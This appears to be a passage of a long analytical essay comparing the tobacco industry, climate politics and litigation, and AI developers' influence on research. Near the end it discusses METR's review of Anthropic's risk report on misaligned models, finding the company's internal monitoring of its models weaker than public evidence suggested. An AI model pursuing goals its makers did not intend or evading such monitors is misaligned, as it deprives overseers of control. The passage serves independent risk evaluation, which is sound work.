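These numbers depend on how much further smoking would have spread. To reach Warner's range, consumption per adult would have had to grow by 1.2% to 1.4% a year after 1963. It grew faster than that in the late 1950s but did not grow at all in 1962. If the habit was already near its natural limit, Warner's estimate is too high, although the health scares of the 1950s may themselves have caused the slowdown. Warner's "campaign" also includes changing social norms and even the companies' promotion of low-tar brands, so the estimate can't be used to judge whether any particular law was worth passing.

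The benefits grew over time. Warner estimated that 789,200 Americans had avoided or postponed an early death by 1985. WAMC's *50 years after landmark warning 8 million fewer smoking deaths* (2014) gives a later estimate, ten times as large, that covers about half a century.

### Smoke in other people's air

In the 1970s tobacco companies increasingly defended smoking as a matter of personal freedom, as they would in court in the 1980s. Activists responded that smokers can accept a risk for themselves but not for the person at the next desk. This argument also gave the non-smoking majority something to ask of employers and airlines as well as legislators.

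Restrictions on smoking in public came before the strongest evidence that smoke harmed non-smokers. Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld called for a "Bill of Rights for the Non-Smoker" in 1971, Arizona restricted smoking in public places in 1973, and by 1975 ten states had some kind of law. Researchers then knew little about disease in non-smokers, and many people simply found smoke unpleasant. When the Roper polling firm asked in 1974 whether smoking was hazardous to non-smokers' health, 46% said yes and 48% said no. By 1976, 51% of Americans favored banning smoking in public places, according to Marist Poll.

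In 1981 a Japanese study reported a high rate of lung cancer among non-smoking women whose husbands smoked, and the two official verdicts against second-hand smoke followed in 1986. Agreement with Roper's question had already reached 68% by 1984, and in another survey in 1986–87, 81% thought exposure to smoke was harmful for non-smokers. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1987 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990. By then, 44 states restricted smoking in at least some places.

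The restrictions also seem to have reinforced one another. CDC's history describes a Connecticut insurance company that restricted smoking in part of its cafeteria in 1976, banned it throughout the cafeteria and in conference rooms in 1983, and by 1986 allowed it only in designated restrooms and lounges. As smokers became fewer and had to leave the room to smoke, smoking lost the protection of being an ordinary part of social life. This is a plausible explanation for why consumption fell so much faster after 1980, even though most people had long believed that smoking causes cancer. But cigarette prices were also rising again in those years, and no study has cleanly separated the two causes.

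### Climate opinion and the party gap

Americans' opinions about the climate never changed in the same steady way. Since 2001 Gallup has asked whether the rise in the Earth's temperature is due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes. The share choosing human activities hit a low of 50% in 2010 and a high of 68% in 2017, and was 64% in March 2026. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* breaks the answers down by party.

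| Chose human activities | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% |

The gap between the two parties has grown from 20 points to 62. In 2001, when the IPCC called the answer "likely", a majority of Republicans accepted it. Twenty-five years later, the IPCC calls it "unequivocal", and just over a quarter of Republicans accept it.

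The longest academic polling series, from Yale and George Mason universities, shows almost no net change. In 2008, 71% of Americans thought global warming was happening and 57% thought humans were mostly responsible. The 2026 figures were 68% and 59%, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a summary by the National Center for Science Education. Both shares had fallen by at least ten points by early 2010, but later recovered.

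Poll results on climate change depend heavily on how the question is worded. YouGov (2026) found that 59% of people said human activity was changing the climate, while Pew Research Center found only 48% a month later. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) lists Pew's response options, which included "not sure", chosen by 17%. Gallup's wording makes undecided people more likely to pick a side. The 16-point difference between Gallup and Pew in the same month is nearly as large as the range of Gallup's results over 25 years, so comparing one pollster's old figure with another's new one doesn't reliably show how opinion has changed. The party gap doesn't depend on wording in the same way. Pew Research Center (2026) puts it at 54 points and hasn't found it below 46 since 2016.

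Other countries are less divided about the cause. In a 2014 Ipsos poll of twenty countries, 54% of Americans agreed that climate change was largely the result of human activity, the lowest share of any country polled, compared with 64% in Britain and 93% in China. The samples were online, which in poorer countries mostly reach educated people in cities, so the comparison with Britain is more reliable than the one with China.

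The American gap may eventually narrow as younger Republicans replace older ones. In a poll described in NCSE's *Are younger Republicans warming up to climate change?*, 42% of Republicans under 45 said human activities entirely or mostly cause climate change, compared with 29% of older Republicans. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that nearly half of Republicans under 30 want the federal government to do more, compared with 21% of those over 50. Younger people could still change their views as they get older.

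### Did opinion follow science, exposure or law?

The exposure of the cigarette companies cannot explain why Americans accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer, because 94% already accepted it in 1990, four years before the Brown & Williamson papers leaked. Laws restricting smoking cannot explain it either, since a majority believed in the link before Congress required the first warning label in 1965. The scientific evidence fits the timing much better, although dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can establish one. Belief rose after the first big studies, jumped after the 1964 Surgeon General's report, and came later for heart disease, where the evidence was weaker. The public still took a decade or more to catch up with researchers.

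Climate opinion does not fit any of the three explanations well. Republicans moved away from the science as it became firmer, so people were not simply following the science. Gallup's lowest reading came in 2010, just after the EPA's endangerment finding and while Congress was debating limits on emissions, so the law did not settle the matter either.

Gallup's national polls can't isolate the effect of exposing Exxon's early research, because other possible influences on opinion arrived within a few months of it. Journalists published the research in the autumn of 2015, and from the following spring at least 60% of Americans blamed human activity for global warming in every Gallup poll. But that winter was also unusually warm, and Gallup has found that worry about the climate rises by at least five points after such winters. Governments had adopted the Paris climate agreement in December,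 and a presidential campaign was under way.

A poll can test the effect of exposure more directly by telling people about the deception partway through. The Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns for lawsuits against oil companies, did this with 954 voters in South Carolina. Its *Climate Integrity Polling Memo* (2023) reports that support for suing the companies rose from 68% to 69%, and the share who wanted them to pay all or most of the costs rose from 58% to 60%. The group had good reason to hope for a bigger change. However, these questions were about blame and money, and people who already favoured a lawsuit had little room to become more supportive.

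Party leadership explains the climate figures better than any of the three. The sociologist Riley Dunlap analysed Gallup's polls, and Big Think's *Gallup Analysis* interprets the results as showing that partisans follow the politicians they support. Smoking never became a party issue like this. CDC's history notes that senators from both parties sponsored early bills against the industry, that House Democrats were among its main defenders and its main critics, and that President Carter, a Democrat, saw his own health secretary's campaign against smoking as a political liability. A voter in 1975 could not have relied on party loyalty to form a view on lung cancer. The comparison rests on only two cases, which also differ in other ways. Smokers can reduce their own risk by quitting, whereas nobody can do much about the climate without government action that some voters dislike for other reasons.

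### Can more research deepen a dispute?

The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz proposed an explanation for this kind of deadlock in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004). He argued that nature is complex enough for different disciplines to study it in different ways and produce sound results that favour different policies. When people disagree about values, such as how much to sacrifice for future generations, each side can find legitimate science to support its position, and more research gives both sides more evidence to use. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity", and regards much scientific uncertainty as a lack of fit between competing kinds of expertise rather than a shortage of facts.

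One of Sarewitz's examples is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Years of research into how fast water seeps through the rock made scientists less certain of the answer. Another is the disputed presidential vote in Florida in 2000. A legal process ended that dispute, and Sarewitz thinks that experts asked to establish the true count would have argued indefinitely. He concludes that people should first argue openly about their values and settle on a goal through politics, and that scientists can then help them reach it.

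Smoking is the obvious counterexample, because more research on lung cancer did persuade the public. Sarewitz could answer that nobody was in favour of lung cancer, so there was no conflict of values for the research to intensify. That answer seems right but incomplete. It fits the dispute's later move to personal freedom and indoor air, but new evidence helped there too. Studies of second-hand smoke showed that one person's freedom to smoke harmed other people's health, which changed the terms of the argument about freedom.

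Naomi Oreskes gave a different answer in *Science and public policy* (2004), published in the same journal issue. Oreskes argued that scientists make a mistake when they try to supply the proof that opponents of regulation demand. Science rarely proves anything beyond dispute, but it can produce a stable expert consensus, which is a good enough basis for a decision. On this view, the problem is the standard of evidence people demand, and doing less research would not help.

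The timing is also a problem for Sarewitz's argument. Conservatives already disliked regulation in 2001, when 52% of Republicans accepted that humans were warming the planet. Their basic values can't have changed enough since then to explain the fall to 28%. Someone had to connect those values to a position on the science, and both politicians and industry-funded campaigns did. Sarewitz's account does help explain why, after that, another IPCC report changed so few minds. Trust in scientists now divides by party too. The Spokesman-Review reports a poll in which 90% of Democrats but only 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them.

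The polls give some support to the idea that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the facts. After the EPA announced the repeal of the endangerment finding, 74% of registered voters still supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*. Support was 76% among liberal and moderate Republicans and 45% among conservative ones. A year earlier, overall support was 75%, according to George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025). People can easily support a rule in a survey that doesn't mention its price, and few choose a candidate on this issue alone, which may be why an administration could repeal the finding when about three quarters of voters supported regulation.

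## Climate change in court and at the regulator

Congress gave the FDA power over cigarettes, so a later administration cannot simply decide that the agency never had it. Congress has never passed a comparable law on greenhouse gases. The EPA limited them under the 1970 Clean Air Act after the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered them. That left a future EPA free to argue that the Act did not cover them.

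### How the EPA came to regulate greenhouse gases

Nineteen organisations petitioned the EPA in 1999 to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency refused in 2003, arguing that the Clean Air Act dealt with local pollution and not with the global climate. It also cited the Supreme Court's 2000 decision that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes. Brown & Williamson had won that case by arguing that Congress would not give an agency such a large decision without saying so clearly, and the EPA applied the same reasoning to carbon dioxide.

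Massachusetts and 11 other states sued, and in 2007 they won *Massachusetts v. EPA* by five votes to four. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), a Harvard Law School analysis by Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, explains that the court had "little trouble" fitting greenhouse gases into the Act's definition of an air pollutant. The court rejected the comparison with cigarettes, partly because the EPA could not point to any act of Congress that conflicted with regulating emissions. The agency could now refuse to act only if it determined that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it had a reasonable explanation for not making what the court called a "scientific judgment" on the question.

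The EPA made that judgment in December 2009, relying mainly on assessments by the IPCC and two American scientific bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) describes two parts of the endangerment finding. The agency first found that six greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, for example through heat waves, ozone pollution, extreme weather, rising seas and damage to water supplies. It then found that American vehicles contribute to the problem. In 2005 these vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 23% of the country's. Only China, Russia, India and the United States as a whole emitted more.

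Once the agency had made both findings, the Act required it to set limits. It set them for cars in 2010 and heavier vehicles in 2011, and later tightened them. Only the vehicle limits depended legally on the 2009 finding. The rules for power plants, oil and gas facilities and aircraft had their own legal basis but cited the finding for scientific support, so the repeal weakens those rules but does not end them.

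### A report by five scientists

In August 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the finding on two grounds, according to *Regulatory Reset*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The first was that the Act had never given the agency the authority. The second was that the science was not reliable enough, and for this the agency relied heavily on a draft report from the Department of Energy's Climate Working Group.

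The group consisted of five scientists known for disputing mainstream views on the climate. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked them, and that emails show their task was to give the EPA a scientific case for repeal. Citing their work, the EPA called many of the assumptions behind the 2009 finding "unduly pessimistic" and said the finding had ignored the benefits of a warmer climate.

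The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the federal government, answered in a report that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over the department's use of the group. According to E&E News' *Judge pauses legal battle over DOE climate report*, they relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires the government's outside advisers to meet in public and represent a balance of views. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Climate Brief* reports that a federal court found the administration had broken the law when it formed the group.

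In 1998, the American Petroleum Institute's team also planned to recruit five scientists. It wanted newcomers to the debate, whereas the Energy Department chose people who had argued their case for years and presumably believed it. Sincere dissent is different from manufactured doubt, but a department that privately appoints only dissenters to support a decision it already favours is doing something very close to selective sharing.

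### How the EPA justified the repeal

The EPA's final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), does not use the report. The agency wrote that its reading of the law made it "unnecessary and inappropriate to resolve outstanding scientific questions" about the climate. It added that it was not endorsing the 2009 science, about which its administrator, Lee Zeldin, still had concerns.

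Its main legal arguments appear below, with the objections that Kranz and colleagues draw largely from the 2007 ruling.

| EPA's argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| "Air pollution" means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure | This section of the Act contains no such phrase, and the court rejected a similar argument in 2007 |
| The agency must write the limits together with the finding, and weigh their cost | The court treated the design of the limits, including their cost, as a separate question |
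| New American vehicles do too little harm by themselves | The court called the contribution of American vehicles "meaningful" |
| Congress must clearly authorise a decision this large | The court found the Act's wording broad but clear |

The EPA's case is stronger than the table suggests, because the Supreme Court has changed since 2007. In 2014 and 2022 it blocked EPA attempts to regulate greenhouse gases from power plants and other fixed sources. The 2022 decision relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great importance and grew partly out of the cigarette case. In 2024 the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. All five justices in the 2007 majority have left the court, while three of the four dissenters remain. The agency also points out that Congress considered giving it express authority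 over greenhouse gases between 2007 and 2009 but did not. Kranz and colleagues answer that Congress has never rejected the authority either, and has built on it in later laws.

The EPA's remaining argument is that the limits are futile. Using a standard climate model, the agency estimated that if every American car and truck stopped emitting greenhouse gases, warming by 2100 would be reduced by 0.037 °C, about 3% of the 1.28 °C that the model projects after 2027. The limits apply only to new vehicles, so the agency halved the figure to 0.019 °C. It called the effect trivial and noted that measured global temperature varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025.

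The calculation may well be right, but about 35 contributions of 0.037 °C would account for all of the projected warming. If each one is too small to regulate, the government can regulate none of them. In 2007 the Supreme Court said that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time rather than solve them all at once. The comparison with recent variation is also weak, because warm and cool years largely average out, while a lasting difference in temperature does not.

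Kranz and colleagues conclude that the repeal still depends on the scientific claim that the emissions are too small to matter. The EPA supported that claim with mainstream climate models while saying it doubted them. ExxonMobil had made a similar move in its advertisements years earlier, when it stopped disputing the warming and focused on what to do about it.

The economic case is also less clear than the government's announcement suggested. President Trump said the repeal would eliminate more than $1.3 trillion in costs. Guillén and Chemnick found almost $1.5 trillion in new costs in the agency's own analysis, mostly for fuel, maintenance, insurance and traffic congestion, before counting damage to health or the climate. The same analysis shows a net saving of $250 billion if fuel is cheaper than expected. The agency says it did not rely on any of these figures.

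The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program thinks the EPA gave up the scientific argument because it probably expected the argument to fail in court, given the National Academies' response and the ruling against the Energy Department. A legal argument could also have a more lasting effect. If the EPA had called the science too uncertain, a later administration could have reviewed the evidence and found the opposite. If the courts agree that this part of the Act does not cover climate change, no administration can restore the vehicle limits under it until Congress changes the law. Scientific agreement seems to have limited what the government was willing to argue in court, though it did not save the policy.

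### The challenge in the appeals court

Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February 2026, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program records that 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties followed in March. In May a group of young people asked the court to suspend the repeal during the case. They estimated that leaving the repeal in force would add 942 million metric tons of carbon dioxide (Guillén, 2026, *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding*).

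The case has moved slowly. In April the court decided to deal with preliminary motions before setting a timetable for the main arguments (Menton, 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). It still had not set one by mid-August, according to the climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That? (*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026). At the end of July, many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days and make the EPA redo its futility analysis. They objected that the agency had replaced the five scientists' report with new modelling after the public comment period closed.

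Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers of stalling in the hope that a Democratic president will take office in 2029. That would be a sensible strategy, but carmakers can sell vehicles without greenhouse gas limits in the meantime. The objection to the modelling also has some merit, because the futility argument depends on the modelling and the law entitles the public to comment on the evidence behind a rule.

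### Deception suits against oil companies

Cities, counties and states have also sued the oil companies, mostly in state courts. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, counts more than two dozen such cases, which accuse the companies of misleading the public about climate change and obstructing efforts to cut emissions. Like the states that sued the cigarette companies, these governments want the industry to pay for harm to the public. Some rely on consumer protection laws, and others on the older law of nuisance and trespass, which covers interference with public rights and with property. Exxon's internal documents provide much of the evidence.

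Few of the cases have reached discovery. The companies first spent years trying, mostly without success, to move them to federal court, where they expected to do better. They then argued that federal law rules out such suits. Judges usually settle questions like these before they make a company open its files. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018, and eight years later the case was still in its early stages. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco companies produced a settlement and millions of pages of documents in less than four years.

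State judges have disagreed about whether the suits can go ahead. The supreme courts of Hawaii and Colorado allowed them, but a Maryland judge dismissed Baltimore's in 2024. A related case did reach trial in 2019, in which New York's attorney general accused Exxon of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. Exxon won, but the case was about its accounts, so the result is weak evidence of how a jury would treat the claim that Exxon misled the public.

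### Suncor v. Boulder County

The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal in the Boulder case on 5 October 2026. Boulder wants the companies to help pay for adapting to climate change (Johnson, 2026, *Supreme Court's new term kicks off with blockbuster climate change case*). *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) gives the fullest account of the arguments.

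The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued that the structure of the Constitution prevents a state from regulating or penalising conduct beyond its borders, so only federal law can deal with worldwide emissions. The companies also say that the Clean Air Act overrides Boulder's claims, and the Trump administration supports them. In August they had warned that the suit would let juries decide energy policy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*. This worry is reasonable, because juries in dozens of places could award damages for the same emissions under different state laws, and none would have to consider the effect on the country's energy supply.

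Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the case was "about deception and about producers", not emissions. Justice Elena Kagan noted that such a case would resemble the tobacco suits, but she also suggested that Boulder's theory seems to hold the companies responsible for excessive emissions. This is the weakest point in Boulder's case, because even if the companies lied, emissions did the damage. Boulder would have to show how much less fuel people would have burned if the companies had been honest, which no memo, simulation or experiment has come close to measuring.

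Several justices doubted the constitutional argument. Kagan asked what text and precedent supported it, and Chief Justice John Roberts said that people can often sue in their own state over harm caused from outside it. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedents" limiting state law in interstate pollution disputes. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* describes justices who were reluctant to call the suits unconstitutional but questioned whether they could survive.

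The court may leave the question undecided. It can generally review a state case only after the state's own courts have finished with it, and Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Clarence Thomas asked whether this appeal had come too early. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in another oil company, is not taking part, so the court could split four to four. Either outcome would let Boulder's suit continue in Colorado without settling the question nationally. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

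The repeal of the endangerment finding weakens the companies' argument that the Clean Air Act leaves no room for state suits. In 2011 the Supreme Court stopped several states from suing power companies over greenhouse gases under federal common law, because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating those emissions. The EPA now says that Congress never gave it the power to limit vehicle emissions to protect the climate. The more of this authority the agency disclaims, the harder the companies' argument is to make. In August, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the Boulder case might be delaying the administration's next repeal.

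Congress could stop the suits whatever the court decides. In September 2026, three weeks before the hearing, InsideClimate News reported that Republicans had introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits. Congress gave gun makers similar protection in 2005. Cigarette companies sought partial protection in the deal that the Senate defeated in 1998, and then had to settle with the states without it. If Congress had shielded the cigarette companies in 1994, most of their files would probably still be secret.

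### Rulings outside the United States

Courts elsewhere have mostly ruled on what governments must do. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found, in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about the climate. The International Court of Justice went further in July 2025, advising unanimously in a non-binding opinion that international law obliges states to protect the climate, and that a state may break the law by failing to control fossil fuel production, consumption or subsidies. Claims against companies have been less successful. A Dutch court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2024. In 2025 a German court rejected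 a Peruvian farmer's claim against the power company RWE. The appeals court and the German court both accepted that a large emitter can have legal duties over climate change, and none of these courts treated human-caused warming as an open question.

### Why the tobacco settlement is hard to repeat

Climate damage is harder to pin on one company than a smoker's illness, because a smoker's lawyer could usually name the brand the smoker had bought. The Marshall Fire destroyed roughly 1,000 buildings in Boulder County in December 2021, and even if warming made such a fire more likely, nobody can trace the damage to one company's oil. The EPA uses the same difficulty to argue against regulation, describing the link between emissions and harm as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote". The racketeering case against the cigarette companies avoided this problem because it was about deception, not anyone's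 illness. But the federal government, which brought that case, is now arguing on the oil companies' side.

Cigarette prices were also easier to raise than fuel prices would be, because most adults did not smoke and the companies could pass the settlement's cost on to those who did. Almost everyone uses fossil fuels, including the governments that are suing, so a similar settlement would raise prices for nearly every household and business. Widespread use also gives the oil companies a version of the "free choice" defence, since their customers have known about climate change for decades and kept buying fuel. That defence is weaker than it was for cigarettes, because people harmed by a warmer climate may have burned very little fuel themselves.

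Politics may be the greatest obstacle. Forty-six states, including both Republican- and Democratic-led ones, signed the tobacco settlement, but only 24 joined the March challenge to the repeal of the endangerment finding. Republicans in Congress are also trying to stop the deception suits. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program says industry largely did not want the repeal. If so, further concessions from the companies would not restore the vehicle limits, because the administration had its own reasons for repealing them.

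## AI developers' measured influence on research and debate

No AI developer has had its internal files disclosed on the scale of the tobacco cases. Most of the evidence about developers' influence therefore comes from counting what outsiders can see, such as who wrote a paper, who funded it, whom reporters quoted and who wrote to regulators.

Payment records show only that a company had a chance to influence research. Showing that the company distorted a result requires comparing that result with independent work on the same question, or finding a flaw that favours the company. Influence over which questions researchers study is harder to detect, because every published result may be sound. For example, the sugar industry helped pay for work on a vaccine against tooth decay, and there is no record of the studies on eating less sugar that researchers might have done instead.

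### Who does the research

Companies dominated AI research before chatbots were widely used. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading conferences with a company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By then, few universities could afford the computing power.

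Newer counts show no decline in industry's role in AI research. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. Maarten Bosten and Bennett Kleinberg (2025) found that more than a third of the 2024 papers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, had at least one author affiliated with a company.

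In 2021, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry and examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies.

None of these figures shows that a result is wrong. Companies hire AI researchers mainly to build products, just as cigarette makers hired chemists, and a professor who once took a Google grant may since have criticised Google. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) points out that technology companies also sponsor the main academic conferences on harm from algorithms. The paper appeared at one of those conferences, so sponsorship evidently doesn't prevent such criticism, though it may create goodwill towards the sponsors.

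For AI risk, it matters which questions the companies study. Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025) compared 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Over time, the companies worked more on aligning and testing models before release and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, and features that persuade or addict users.

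Companies worried about lawsuits might well avoid those subjects. But companies also have good reason to test a model before releasing it, and some people think alignment is the most important problem. The comparison covers eleven institutions, so it doesn't show what share of all AI risk research developers conduct or fund. Free computing credits and early access to models would also make that share hard to calculate.

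### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Researchers have examined company ties more closely in social media research, where scientists also depend on companies for data. Several of the same companies now develop AI. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues collected 295 papers by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for anyone who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand. They counted ties recent enough for the journal's own rules to require disclosure, which meant within three to five years.

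| Kind of tie | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| An author declared a competing interest | 13% |
| A reader could find some tie in the paper | 20% |
| Public records showed that an author had a tie | 49% |
| An author or an academic editor had a tie | 66% |
| An author, editor or reviewer had a tie (estimate) | 80% |

In 227 of the papers, the authors explicitly declared that they had no competing interests. The records showed a tie for 42% of these.

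The 49% includes every paper with at least one author who had a tie, but only 21% of authors had one. Ties were concentrated, with the top tenth of authors accounting for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. If ties had been spread evenly, about 61% of four-author papers would have included at least one author with a tie. Authors with ties were also prominent in the sample, since nearly everyone with six or more papers had one.

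The definition is also broad. It counts someone with a Google grant who studies Twitter, although Google has no obvious interest in the result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that findings about one platform can affect all of them. The search also missed much of the funding. Public records showed only 14% of the company-funded years that the team found by checking editors' CVs. The last row of the table is the least certain, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who let the journals name them.

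The editors' ties are perhaps the most worrying. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and the published papers disclosed none of these ties. These editors also handled papers by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no such case among the other editors.

A missing disclosure does not make a finding false, and this study did not test whether papers with ties reached different conclusions. It did find that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which mostly concerns users' behaviour, and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies would benefit if scientists studied users instead of products. But the study can't show whether companies changed scientists' interests or funded scientists whose interests already suited them. Holman and Bruner's simulations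 suggest that the second would be enough to bias a field.

The papers with company ties also received about twice as much attention from other scientists, journalists and policymakers alike. This could be because companies publicize the papers or because they can provide better data.

### How a result can favour a company

The evidence for distorted results consists of individual cases. Bak-Coleman and colleagues gave an example in 2025 that involves no false data. Scientists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. When they test many outcomes, some will pass by luck, so careful researchers apply a correction that makes the test stricter.

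Meta's researchers used a lenient 10% significance threshold in a study of whether Facebook improves well-being. Studies of the 2020 US election, which Meta ran jointly with academics, applied a stricter statistical correction to possible harms. One of them estimated that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The result would have been significant under the 10% threshold used in the well-being study.

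This shows how a company's published research can make benefits look more certain than harms even when each paper is defensible. It isn't evidence of a plan, because the election researchers were following good practice and different people ran the two studies. The choice of experiment can have the same effect. Many studies ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks, which is unlikely to undo a harm that took years to develop.

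### The objections and the Meta documents

Cailin O'Connor, who co-authored both papers and the propagandist simulation, describes the reaction in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026). Academics with company funding or collaborators called the work polemical and asked the team to tone it down. They said their friends at Meta were good people and good researchers, and that social media does not do the kind of harm that tobacco and oil do.

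The point about good researchers may be true, but selective funding can influence research even when the researchers are good. The point about harm is stronger. Scientists still disagree about how much social media damages teenagers' mental health, so nobody can accuse Meta of disputing a settled answer, as the cigarette companies did after 1964. O'Connor's co-authors also disclose their own ties to technology companies. One was on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, and Microsoft has funded a research centre that two of them belong to.

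In October 2026 a lawsuit over harm to minors brought out internal Meta documents. Meta had included lawyers in sensitive correspondence and claimed attorney-client privilege, much as Reynolds did with Frank Colby's scientific reports, and the judge rejected the claim. O'Connor lists what the documents contain:

- plans to discredit Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who warns about social media and young people
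- complaints from Meta's own researchers that lawyers were blocking studies of youth mental health, with one asking whether "legal" would approve a study "if the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes"
- a plan to work with the National Academies of Sciences and "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore"
- a fallback plan to work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded"

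The last two are unusually direct evidence that a company tried to control which questions scientists asked, for which the paper counts gave only indirect evidence. They don't show that the plan worked. Companies often suggest topics to scientific bodies, which isn't wrong in itself, but it is hard to find an innocent reason for excluding a product's features from a study of its effects. O'Connor is a critic summarising documents that the plaintiffs suing the company wanted released. They are still seeking thousands more, and a fuller set could change the picture.

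### Evaluators who depend on access

Outsiders who study a new AI model need the developer's permission to see most of what matters, including unreleased versions, internal incidents and records of how the company's own staff use it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has obtained more of this access than most. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

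Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks they pose. In its August 2026 report, it judged that misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and they changed no conclusions at its request.

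Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

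In this case, the omission made Anthropic look safer than it was. That doesn't establish why the company withheld the material, since examples of failed monitoring could help someone evade the monitors. But readers of the public report had no way to discover the difference.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people at the evaluator METR employee-level access"), reports that the company cannot veto METR's published risk analysis but can still remove confidential information. The first large assessment with greater access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted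 most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and many safety advocates share it. But a company that wanted to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell these motives apart. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, while the tobacco industry's outside scientists had no such arrangement.

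One known difference between the public and private versions is how they describe AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

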